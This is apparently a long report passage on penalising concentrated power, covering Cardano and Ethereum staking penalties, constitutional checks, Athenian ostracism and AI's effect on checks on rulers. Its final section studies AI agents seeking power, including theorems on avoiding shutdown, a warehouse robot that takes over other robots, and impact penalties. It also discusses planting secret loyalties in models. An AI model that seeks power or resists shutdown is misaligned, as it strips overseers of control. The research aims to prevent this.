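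In simulations, the bonus worked if it was large enough. Blockchain Technology Lab's *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano’s Rewards Scheme* (2022) describes runs with 1,000 stakeholders and a target of ten pools. At the bonus strength Cardano used, ten different operators ended up with one pool each. When the bonus was a hundred times weaker, there were still ten pools, but one operator ran five of them. A very strong bonus favors rich operators, because only they can pledge enough to earn it.

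The real network has not followed the simulation. *The four game player populations of Cardano's reward pipeline* (Henin, 2026) counted 23 operators with several pools in 2020 and 85 in April 2026, when they held about 76% of the stake in pools large enough to produce blocks regularly. The number of operators with a single pool fell from a peak of 555 to 291. Some of the growth in operators with several pools is not evasion, because exchanges such as Coinbase hold coins for many customers and have to open several pools when those coins exceed one pool's cap.

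The bonus was too small to matter to most of these operators. According to Input Output, it adds at most 0.68% a year, while people who delegate their coins earn 2.3%. Henin (2026) found that 42 of the 48 largest operators with several pools gave up the bonus entirely. Most of them use separate keys for each pool, so the blockchain's ownership records reveal only 4 of the 85 fleets. An enforcer who relied on those records would have concluded that splitting was rare.

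*CIP 50*, a Cardano Improvement Proposal, offers a fix that would pay each pool rewards on stake of at most 100 times its operator's pledge. It counted 473 pools with no pledge, which together held 2.7 billion ADA of delegated stake and would earn nothing under the rule. Splitting a pledge between two pools would not raise the operator's total limit, because the limit is proportional to the pledge. The rule would stop an operator from building a large fleet of pools on other people's coins, but an operator rich enough to pledge more could still build one.

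### Charging identities that fail together

Ethereum, one of the largest proof-of-stake networks, instead uses simultaneous failures as its signal. Its stake is divided among validators, accounts that vote on new blocks, and one owner can run thousands of them. The network has no record of which validators share an owner. But validators on the same machine, internet connection or software tend to fail at the same time, so the network can set the penalty for each failure according to how much other stake failed with it.

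This avoids the splitting problem. Suppose an owner with a share s runs n equal validators and they all fail together. If each is charged its own share multiplied by the total share that failed, each pays (s/n) × s, and the total is s² however large n is. An owner with 30% pays 0.09 in total, whether under one name or ten. If the ten fail at different times, each pays 0.03² and the total is 0.009 again, but the owner then has to run ten set-ups that really are independent.

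Ethereum already applies this idea to serious offences. A validator that signs contradictory votes or blocks loses part of its stake, which is called slashing. mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, give the part of the penalty that depends on correlation as

3 × validator's balance × (stake slashed around the same time / total stake)

If 10% of all stake breaks the rules together, each offender loses about 30% of its balance. At one third they lose everything. Under the 2023 rules, a validator slashed alone paid nothing under this formula, because the calculation rounded small amounts down to zero. (It still paid a separate initial penalty.)

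Slashing is rare, so it has little effect on the everyday economics of staking. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, suggested extending the idea to ordinary missed votes. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (Buterin, 2024), he first checked whether validators with the same owner fail together. He counted the pairs of validators that belonged to the same known operator and missed the same vote. He then replaced each operator's validators with random ones that had similar failure rates and counted again.

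For brief lapses, where a validator had voted correctly the time before, there were 14.9 million real pairs, compared with 8.4 million in the random comparison. For longer outages, there were 6.5 million and 6.0 million. The signal is therefore strong for brief lapses and weak for longer outages.

Buterin's proposed penalty rises with the number of failures in the current voting slot relative to the average for the previous 32 slots, up to four times the normal amount. Usually, only a few dozen validators fail in a slot. A large operator has more validators than that voting in each slot, so its failures raise its own penalty, while a small operator's failures barely change the penalty it faces.

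When he applied the rule to past data, it reduced the big operators' advantage only slightly. Under a uniform penalty, small operators lost 1.42 times as much per unit of stake as big ones, because they fail more often. Under the new rule, the ratio in his table is 1.40, though he describes the improvement as a fall from about 1.4 to 1.3. On a stricter test that also counted late votes as failures, the ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.10.

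Buterin argues that an operator who escapes the penalty by giving each validator its own machine and connection also gives up its economies of scale. A home staker replied that hardware accounts for the smaller part of those economies. A large operator writes its monitoring and repair software once and copies it to every new site, while someone with two machines at home has to do much of that work by hand.

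### The formula in EIP-7716

*EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), which Buterin co-wrote, turned the idea into a formal proposal. Its first version added very little to existing penalties. *Diseconomies of Scale*, a discussion of the proposal, explains that the extra penalty faded back to normal even if an operator stayed offline. The total extra charge was the same however long the outage lasted, so raising the maximum penalty only concentrated that total into less time. In replays of four real incidents, the cost to validators rose by 1% to 16%.

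A 2026 revision replaced the mechanism. It multiplies the main penalty for being offline by

1 + 765 × (share of stake offline now − recent average share offline)

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 256, which it reaches when an extra third of the stake is offline. The recent average moves slowly, covering half the distance to a new level in about six days. A validator that fails alone pays what it pays today. If 10% of the stake fails together, the multiplier starts at about 78, and a validator that is down for a day loses about three and a half weeks of rewards. In December 2025 a fault in Prysm, one of the programs that validators run, took almost 30% of the stake offline. The revised rule would have made that outage 45 times as costly to the validators involved.

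dapplion and colleagues considered several ways to game the rule. An operator could deliberately keep validators offline to raise the average before a planned failure, but halving the penalty for a 10% outage would mean keeping about 5% of all stake offline for weeks, at full cost and in public view. They also have the network destroy the extra penalties instead of paying them to validators that stayed online, who could otherwise profit from knocking their rivals out.

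The rule also adds relatively little penalty for slow repairs, because small operators take longer to recover. In a replay of the Prysm outage, a validator that took 24 to 36 hours to return paid 1.5 times as much as one that took 6 to 8 hours, compared with 4.7 times as much under the existing rules.

### Correlation that nobody chose

Honest operators can also fail at the same time as others under separate ownership. dapplion and colleagues calculate that a validator offline for six hours while 40% of the stake is down would lose about three weeks of rewards, even if its own outage had a separate cause. They call this unavoidable, because the network can detect only that the validators failed together. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal warned that operators in Latin America and Africa, who already miss votes regularly, might be penalized more for their region's poor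 connections and leave, which would reduce the diversity the penalty is supposed to encourage. Another pointed out that an attacker who found a flaw in widely used software could make thousands of independent operators fail together and incur the penalty.

Supporters reply that operators can choose less popular software, cloud providers and locations. An operator who runs a less common program and stays online when the dominant one fails pays nothing extra, and a fault in a program that runs 3% of the stake draws a much smaller penalty than one in a program that runs 30%. This is a good answer for a company deciding where to put its next thousand validators, but a weaker one for a home staker with only one internet provider available. dapplion and colleagues themselves write that outages above 20% of the stake, which draw the highest penalties, come from combinations of operators that no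 single decision controls.

A more serious weakness for limiting concentration of power is that the penalty depends on shared equipment, not shared ownership. An owner with 30% of the stake who spreads it over ten independent set-ups pays no more than ten unrelated owners would, and can still make all ten vote the same way. Buterin concedes that it may be impossible to reward political decentralisation, as opposed to varied infrastructure, from inside the network. But the extra set-ups cost money, which gives small operators a better chance to compete.

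Ethereum has no immediate plans to adopt EIP-7716. In *EF Protocol* (2026), Ethereum Foundation teams graded proposals for an upgrade called Hegotá in September 2026, and this one averaged 0.83 out of 4. The teams objected that it would add complexity without helping with priorities such as protection against quantum computers, but they did not dispute that correlation is a useful signal. The upgrade's official list, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), now has EIP-7716 under "Declined for Inclusion", and the proposal is still a draft. For now, Ethereum penalizes validators more for failing together only when they break the rules or when more than a third of the stake goes offline.

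## Who applies the penalty: checks and balances

Ethereum applies penalties through a program that all the participants run. In a government, people have to impose the penalties, and the people best placed to do so usually want power themselves. Power here means influence over what others get, which for officials comes mostly from their legal authority. A constitution with checks and balances uses this desire for power by giving each branch ways to obstruct or punish the others when they overreach.

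Rivals watch each other closely and have a reason to act, so they can make good enforcers. But the target may capture them through money or loyalty, or may be too strong for them. Rivals may also use their position to concentrate power themselves, or penalize challengers to protect whoever is already on top.

### Written limits and rival branches

In early 1788, while Americans were deciding whether to ratify the proposed US constitution, James Madison was writing newspaper essays in its favour. In *The Federalist 48*, he argued that it was not enough to write down each branch's limits and trust these "parchment barriers" to hold, because several states had already tried this without success.

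Virginia's constitution required the legislature, the executive and the courts to stay separate. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, who reported that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged in court and was getting used to directing the executive. The governor and the judges could hardly object, because the legislature controlled their pay and whether some of them kept their jobs.

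Pennsylvania had an enforcer of sorts, a Council of Censors whose duties included checking whether the other branches had respected the constitution. When it met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and altered judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. Both sides in the council accepted most of these facts, but no penalty followed. In *The Federalist 50*, Madison wrote that the council's leading members had held office in the governments they were judging, and that he knew of no case in which its rulings had changed the legislature's practice.

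The state legislatures had grown strong partly because, in Madison's view, the people who wrote the state constitutions had focused on the danger of a hereditary monarch and forgotten that an elected assembly could also take all power. An assembly that controls the governor's salary can stop the governor from becoming a king, but then somebody has to restrain the assembly.

Madison's remedy appeared five days later in *The Federalist 51*. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) The essay argued that the people who run each branch need both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the others. The means include vetoes and control over money. The motive comes from tying officials' ambitions to the authority of their office, so that a senator who defends the Senate also defends his own importance. For this to work,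 the branches should have as little say as possible in each other's appointments and pay.

He also wrote that the defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". This is close to the share model's condition that the penalty rate must exceed the reinforcement rate. For example, a branch that can only protest will lose to one that gains new powers every year.

Madison did not think the branches could be equally strong, because the legislature tends to dominate in a republic. He therefore wanted to divide it into two chambers elected by different methods. Elsewhere in this report, splitting is a way to lower a penalty, but here the designer of the government uses it to restrain the strongest actor. This works only if the two chambers answer to different people. Madison counted the division between the states and the federal government as a second layer of protection.

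The executive was weaker than the legislature and needed reinforcement, but Madison doubted that an absolute veto was the answer. A president might not dare to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. As a compromise, the Constitution gives the president a veto that two-thirds of each chamber can override.

### Checks compared with a penalty loop

Constitutional checks have the same five parts as baseball's luxury tax, but each part is much looser:

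| Part | Luxury tax | Checks and balances |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | payroll | a rival's judgement that someone has overstepped |
| Schedule | rates that rise with the excess | a few steps, such as blocking a bill, withholding money or removing an official |
| Payer | the club | the official or branch that loses the bill, the money or the post |
| Timing | after the season | whenever a rival notices and chooses to act |
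| Enforcer | the league | the other branches, and voters |

The biggest difference between the luxury tax and a constitutional check is what triggers the penalty. The luxury tax applies to a large payroll even if the club has broken no rule. A constitutional check usually applies to an act, such as spending money without permission, and not to the amount of power someone holds, so a president who gains authority lawfully may face no penalty. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, notes in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that American presidents draw many of their emergency powers from laws Congress passed. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke.

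Many checks also work more like caps than like penalties. If a law needs the consent of two chambers, one chamber cannot pass it alone by accepting a larger penalty. When penalties do exist, the maximum is removal from office.

Under Madison's design, every enforcer is also a target, unlike a baseball league, which does not compete for the championship. Strengthening one branch against another therefore also increases the power that others must restrain. Madison wanted to fortify the president because he expected the legislature to be the main threat. Rozenshtein describes almost the reverse, with presidents of both parties expanding their powers for decades. Defences distributed to suit one period can be badly wrong for another, just as a feedback gain set for one growth rate fails when the rate rises.

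### Ostracism and the protection of incumbents

Ancient Athens did penalise prominence itself. Ostracism let the citizens banish a man who had committed no offence, and it worked as follows:

1. Once a year, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism at all.
2. If it agreed, citizens came to the marketplace about two months later, each with a piece of broken pottery, or *ostrakon*, on which they had scratched a name.
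3. Officials counted the pieces. In Plutarch's account, the vote was valid only if there were at least 6,000 in total, and the man with the most votes then had to go. The historian Philochorus instead put the requirement at 6,000 votes against one man, which would have been much harder to meet.
4. The man had ten days to leave and could not return for ten years, unless the city recalled him early. He kept his citizenship and his property.

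Athenian ostracism removed a leader from the place where he had influence but let his family keep their land, which gave them less reason for revenge. However, the penalty was ten years' exile whether the man was a would-be tyrant or only slightly more prominent than his rivals, and only one man could be exiled this way each year.

The first men Athens ostracized, from 487 BC, were associates of the tyrants it had expelled a generation earlier. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a history from Aristotle's school, recounts that after a few years voters began to remove anyone who seemed too powerful, starting with Xanthippus.

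Ostracism was meant to restrain the most powerful man in Athens, but it was decided by vote, which favoured leaders with an organised following. Archaeologists found about 190 potsherds with the name of Themistocles, a famous general, in a well near the Acropolis. Only 14 people had written them, so a group of his opponents had probably prepared them to hand out. In 443 BC the Athenians ostracised Thucydides, son of Melesias, the main rival of Pericles, who was the most powerful man in the city. According to Plutarch, Pericles then won election as general every year for the next fifteen years.

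In the last known ostracism, in about 416 BC, the two leading politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades, each had reason to fear the vote. Plutarch writes that they combined their followers against a third man, Hyperbolus. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2,300 citizens intend to vote against Nicias, 2,200 against Alcibiades and 1,500 against Hyperbolus, which would exile Nicias. If 60% of those opposing each leader switch to Hyperbolus, he gets 4,200 votes and goes into exile, while the two more powerful men get about 900 each and stay.

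Athens apparently never held another ostracism. Aristotle accepted in the *Politics* that there was some justice in removing people with excessive power, but he complained that cities had used ostracism to serve factions instead of the good of their constitutions.

### When separate branches work together

Nicias and Alcibiades were rivals who had more to gain from a deal than from a fight. Economists have studied the same problem in modern governments. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) start from the premise that elections alone do not stop officials from abusing power. They show that separate branches can help if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and both must agree before a policy takes effect.

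One form of checks and balances lets one branch set taxes and another decide how to spend the money. Suppose a government can raise 100 in taxes and the services voters want cost 60. An official who controls both decisions can raise 100, provide the services and keep 40. If the president sets the taxes and the legislature divides the revenue, the legislature can keep the spare 40, while the president gets none of it and takes the blame for high taxes. The president therefore has no reason to raise more than 60.

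The conflict disappears if the two branches collude. They can agree to raise 100, provide the services, and keep 20 each. Voters are then no better off than with one official, even though the constitution still separates the powers.

Separation can even make things worse. Persson and colleagues warn in the working-paper version, *Separation of powers and accountability*, that a badly designed system can create a common-pool problem when each branch can draw on the same treasury without the other's consent. Either branch can take what the other leaves for the public, so neither has much reason for restraint, whereas a single ruler would at least get credit for leaving some.

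Political parties give branches a lasting reason to collude, as Levinson and Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006). NYU Law Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises their view that the central dynamic of government is competition between parties, not branches. Madison expected a senator's ambition to depend on the Senate's authority. If it depends more on the success of a president from the same party, the senator has no motive to resist the president, despite having the power to do so.

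The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes how members of Congress resist presidents of the other party and tend to give way to their own. Party competition can still be an effective check when different parties control different branches. But when one party controls them all, the enforcers and the target belong to the same party, so the penalty weakens just when power is most concentrated.

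An impeached US president can stay in office with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators, because removal requires a two-thirds vote of those present. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Donald Trump, ten fewer than necessary. All 50 members of the Democratic caucus voted to convict, and so did 7 of the 50 Republicans. Party loyalty is one possible reason for this split, and another is the argument, made by some Republicans, that the Senate had no authority to try a president who had already left office.

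### Enforcers who have to act together

If the branches of government will not enforce the limits on a ruler, citizens may have to, but they are strong only as a group. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ.

Take a ruler who wants to seize 3 units of wealth from group A and leave group B alone. Resistance costs each group that takes part 1 unit, and it succeeds only if both resist. The groups then face these outcomes:

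| | B resists | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses 0 |
| A gives in | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses 0 |

If this happens only once, B does better by standing aside whatever A does. A expects this and gives in, because it would lose 4 by resisting alone and 3 by giving in. The ruler succeeds, although the two groups together could have stopped the seizure. A ruler can make this outcome more likely by giving B a share of the proceeds.

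B's calculation changes if the ruler may target another group later. If B has a 50% chance of being the next victim, its expected loss is 1.5, more than it would lose by helping A now. But helping is worthwhile only if B expects A to resist as well. Both "everyone resists" and "nobody resists" can therefore be stable, and which one occurs depends on what the groups expect of each other.

Parchment barriers can therefore be useful if they are clear. A written limit such as a two-term rule lets both groups recognise the same act as a violation and expect each other to react, whereas under a vague limit neither group can be sure the other has noticed. Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only when it is "self-enforcing", meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

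Even a clear limit will not help if one side is much stronger than the others. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, finds that a constitution can enforce itself only if, among other conditions, no party to the dispute has a big advantage in civil conflict. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and a civil war would destroy 20 of them, leaving 80 for the winner. If each party has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war, so both would rather accept a constitution that gives them 50. If one party has a 90% chance, it expects 72 and will respect the constitution only if it gets at least that much. The constitution will then confirm the concentration of power instead of limiting it.

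### Why voters remove checks

A majority of citizens may also decide that they are better off without checks on their leader. In December 1999, 72% of those who voted in Venezuela approved a new constitution that abolished one chamber of the legislature and moved legislative powers to the president, Hugo Chávez. He later gained the power to rule by decree for a year, and then twice more for 18 months each. Voters approved similar constitutions in Ecuador in 2008, with 64% in favor, and in Bolivia in 2009, with 61%.

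In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) explain why sensible voters might remove checks on a president. Checks reduce what a president can take from the treasury. But a president who gets little from office is also cheaper to bribe, so a rich elite can more easily pay him to stop helping the poor.

In their model, the president values money for himself but also cares about the poor majority, to which he belongs. The first units of money matter most to him, and each further unit matters less. Suppose that taxes bring in 100 and that the president's satisfaction is

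2√(20R) + T

where R is what he gets for himself, including bribes, and T is what the poor receive.

With no checks, he keeps 20 and gives the poor 80. At that point, another unit for himself is worth exactly as much to him as another unit for the poor. The elite cannot profitably bribe him, because any further unit for himself is worth less to him than a unit for the poor. A bribe of 20 would raise the first term from 40 to about 57, so he would accept a cut of only about 17 in what the poor receive, which is less than the elite would pay him.

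With checks, the legislature stops him from taking anything, and the poor get 100. But a bribe of 20 now raises the first term from 0 to 40, so he will accept a cut of 40 in what the poor get. The elite pay 20 to save 40, and the poor are left with 60.

Let q be the probability that the elite are organised enough to offer a bribe. The poor expect 100 − 40q with checks and get 80 for certain without them, so they do better without checks if q is more than 50%. By removing checks, voters in effect accept a known amount of theft to insure against the president being bribed. The threshold is higher if the president is very greedy. A president who would keep 60 without checks could, with checks in place, be bribed to leave the poor with nothing, which raises the threshold to 60%.

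Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an honest court that prevents the bribe with probability s, which lowers the chance of bribery from q to q(1 − s). In the example, voters abolish the checks when the chance of bribery is 60%, but they keep them if a court stops half of all bribes, lowering the chance to 30%. A court that the elite can also bribe is much less useful, though the elite then have to pay twice.

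In the model, getting better at bribery helps the elite only up to the threshold. Beyond it, voters remove the checks, and the rich end up worse off than if they had been less organised. In an extended version, greater inequality also makes voters more likely to remove checks, because they have more to lose from a president who changes sides.

The evidence from Latin America fits this explanation but does not confirm it. In all three countries, the presidents campaigned against an "oligarchy" that they accused of controlling politicians, and earlier presidents had promised change and then backed down or failed. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the presidents' speeches do not contain the idea that checks make a leader cheaper to buy. Voters may also have liked the leaders, or distrusted the legislature for other reasons. And the model covers a single period, so it leaves out the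 risk that an unchecked president will later become impossible to remove, a risk Venezuelans took when they gave one man great power to act against the oligarchy.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Besides these formal checks, rulers have always faced the informal one mentioned earlier, their need for many people's cooperation.

AI may remove this check. Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that states have until now needed people to use force, run the bureaucracy and pay taxes. He wrote the post for the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but speaks for himself and not the company. Autonomous weapons could replace cooperative soldiers and police, AI systems could do most of the administrative work, and data centres could produce the taxable income that now comes from workers. A ruler would then have much less reason to bargain with the population. Ball warns that people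 could lose their power even if they continued to vote.

Rozenshtein, whose lecture appeared on the legal website Lawfare, applies a similar argument to the American presidency. The president heads a workforce of nearly 3 million, which is too many people for anyone to supervise in practice. Officials can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. An AI system trained on the president's speeches and decisions could check every memo against his preferences, including on subjects he has never thought about. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Rozenshtein thinks the same technology could search their messages for signs of disloyalty.

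He also says that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI video-analysis system, 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. If each participant in an unlawful project independently had a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody would do so is about two in a billion with 2,000 participants, but 82% with 20.

That calculation overstates how much protection the old arrangement gave, because people's decisions to refuse are not independent, and many brutal governments have found thousands of willing helpers. But it shows why a reduction in staff can matter more than the same reduction in a budget. In the calculation, a project with a hundredth of the participants is hundreds of millions of times more likely to stay secret, not just a hundred times.

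AI also reduces the time enforcers have to respond. Rozenshtein imagines a military system that detects a foreign cyberattack at 3:47 a.m. and completes a counterattack within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the news. Secrecy rules would keep most of the details from Congress, and even the system's designers might not be able to explain its decision.

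In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues in reply to Rozenshtein that the greater risk is a single advisory system in the Oval Office that collects information from the whole government. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, points out that most current restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders or agency rules. The president does not legally have to follow them, so in this area the president is both the target of the penalty and the one who controls it. Constitutional rights, laws on presidential records and Congress's control of funding would still apply.

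Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to reduce most people's bargaining power. But in an interview with Qureshi, she says AI tools could also counter this loss by helping the many people who still have a little power to coordinate much faster than before. In Weingast's game, this would make it easier for groups A and B to resist together. Hadshar notes that the same tools would also help people who are planning a coup.

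There is also a reasonable case for letting AI remove some of the friction. Slow and inconsistent officials obstruct good policies as well as bad ones, and friction is a crude penalty because it does not distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. Rozenshtein himself expects AI to make public services faster and less biased. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* accepts that reasonable people can disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is an appropriate check on a president.

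### Proposals for new checks around AI

Rozenshtein begins with proposals for Congress. It could require the executive to get its approval before using highly capable AI systems, and it could make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. At present, Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. If Congress had to approve each renewal, it could end an emergency by doing nothing, even when divided.

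But a president could veto a law making the change. Rozenshtein also expects presidents to interpret such laws narrowly and to use secrecy to avoid oversight. He is less confident in his remedies than in his diagnosis. He suggests an independent inspector general for AI and more technical experts for Congress and the courts, but warns that the agencies could capture the inspector and that better-informed legislators might still defer to the president.

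DiNapoli has a narrower proposal that relies on a power Congress already has. Congress could fund a presidential AI system only if the system keeps records of the president's questions and its answers. The records would not stop a president from misusing the system, but they would leave evidence for a later enforcer.

Another approach, which Hadshar tells Qureshi she would like to see, is to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. This follows Madison's rule that the defence should match the attack. It would probably help courts and legislators review decisions that they now lack the time or expertise to examine. But LawAI points out that the executive has more responsibilities, and so more opportunities to use AI, and that Congress finds it harder to act together because its members have conflicting aims. Equal access to AI would therefore not make the branches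 equally powerful, nor would it give legislators a motive to resist a president from their own party.

Some proposals would make AI systems part of the check. One is "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful orders much as a conscientious official might. If it worked, it would restore some of the resistance that automation removes. Rozenshtein objects that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. Lawyers often disagree about whether an order is lawful, and whoever trains the model would have to settle many of those disagreements in advance.

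Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. They propose a system in which power is divided among many institutions and all four actors check each other. They say that calling AI systems actors describes what the systems do and does not make them persons.

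Madison wanted each branch to have as little influence as possible over who served in the others. By that test, an AI system is hardly an independent rival to the company that chooses how it behaves and can replace it. An AI system that nobody controlled would be independent, but Madison had doubts about that kind of protector too. Writing about hereditary rulers, he warned that a power independent of society might support an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

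Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, would apply the principle inside organisations that use AI. He objects to letting a single algorithm set the rules for its own operation, carry them out and judge whether the results are acceptable. Giving these tasks to three separate systems would make mistakes and abuses easier to catch. However, the separation could exist in name only, as in Virginia, if all three systems came from the same developer. They might share the same faults, like Ethereum validators that run the same software, or a hidden loyalty to that developer.

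Auditors could look for such loyalties, but this would also shift power. In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar explains that audits could stop a company from planting a secret loyalty in its models to seize power, but could also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to disable the models if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies similarly makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more control over a technology they could abuse. Fining the companies would pose less of this problem than controlling their models directly, because a regulator that collects fines does not get to decide what the models do.

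## Penalising an AI agent for gaining power

The developer of an AI agent can also build a penalty into the agent's training, so that the agent scores well on its task only if it doesn't gain much power. Power means the ability to reach many goals. It is usually measured by how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own, since an agent that has taken over a factory could use it for many other purposes.

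### Why an agent might gain power

In reinforcement learning, the agent's reward comes from a function that assigns a number to each state it can reach. Money, computing power and time help with most tasks, so gaining them can raise the reward even if the designer never thought of them. Staying switched on helps too, since an agent can do hardly any task once it is switched off. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that is told to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole planet into computers to improve its chances. Such an agent doesn't have to like power to seek it, because power is useful for very different goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

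*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises this idea by defining an agent's power in a state as the best reward per step it could get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, such as being off, gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

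Their theorems concern which actions are best. Suppose an agent can either go left and switch off for good, or go right into a room with three places and stay in any of them. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and a patient agent heads for the 4. The 4 is in the room in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is best in three-quarters of the cases.

In the general version, one branch contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, and possibly more. For any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply a similar result to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes open. For most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes, a patient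 agent does best by staying alive.

The proofs cover agents that behave perfectly in a finite environment they can fully observe. Real agents rarely meet these conditions, although the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many kinds of imperfect decision-makers. The theorems also do not show whether an agent that gains power takes it from anyone else. The 2019 paper only conjectures that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

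### What does not follow from the theorems

Some people have used these results to argue that advanced AI is likely to take power from humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad accepts the mathematics but rejects that inference.

One gap in the argument is that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems show only that keeping options open is often best. To support the prediction of a takeover, they would have to show that agents want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

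Counting rearrangements also leaves out the people who choose the rewards. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Helping ranks highest in only 6 of the 24 possible orderings of these acts' moral values, as being off did at the fork, but that is no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to attack her.

Thorstad's other main example replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With nine Dreamland states on the left of the fork and still three states on the right, the highest reward is on the left in 9 of every 12 cases, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. If so, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might treat Dreamland much like being off, in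 which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, though they may not act on them.

These objections are convincing against reading "18 of 24" as a 75% chance that a real agent will resist shutdown. They are less convincing against the weaker claim that power is useful for many goals, so a designer who gets the reward slightly wrong may get an agent that gains power. The penalties below are meant for that case.

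### Task reward minus a weighted penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave such penalties a general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's score on its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ is the penalty weight, which later work writes as λ. They wanted u to have a maximum that the agent could easily come close to, and R to have no maximum. Suppose each paperclip earns 1 point and taking over the steel industry carries a penalty of a million points. An agent that could make two million paperclips after the takeover would go ahead with it. If the task score is capped at 100, the takeover is never worthwhile.

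One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals for the penalty R compares the actual world with one where nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The comparison covers billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, on the assumption that no large project could leave them all unchanged. They admit that an AI that already controlled the world could set these facts to any values, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

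### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent could do instead of changes in the world. The 2019 paper *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* introduced it, and Turner explains it in the thesis.

The designer adds a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. These can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, the action value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The designer also needs a "no-op", written ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences:

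Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), or everything the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Dividing by it keeps the result the same if the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand.

Random goals are informative because different goals often depend on the same abilities. A robot that spills paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder, and a robot that takes over a factory makes many goals easier.

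Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver parcels. Its two auxiliary rewards are for clear aisles and charged batteries, and it can do nothing, use its own cart, or take over all the other robots:

| Action | Task reward | Clear aisles | Charged batteries | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Use own cart | 0.8 | 11 | 9 | (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1 |
| Take over | 1 | 16 | 14 | (6 + 4)/20 = 0.5 |

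Using the cart is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and taking over is worth 1 − 0.5λ. These are equal when 0.4λ = 0.2, or λ = 0.5. The robot takes over when λ is below 0.5, uses its own cart when λ is between 0.5 and 8, and does nothing when λ is above 8, because the penalty for using the cart then exceeds the reward.

Nobody knows these thresholds in advance, so Turner suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the robot would start using its cart just below 8, and the designer could stop there, far above the danger point of 0.5.

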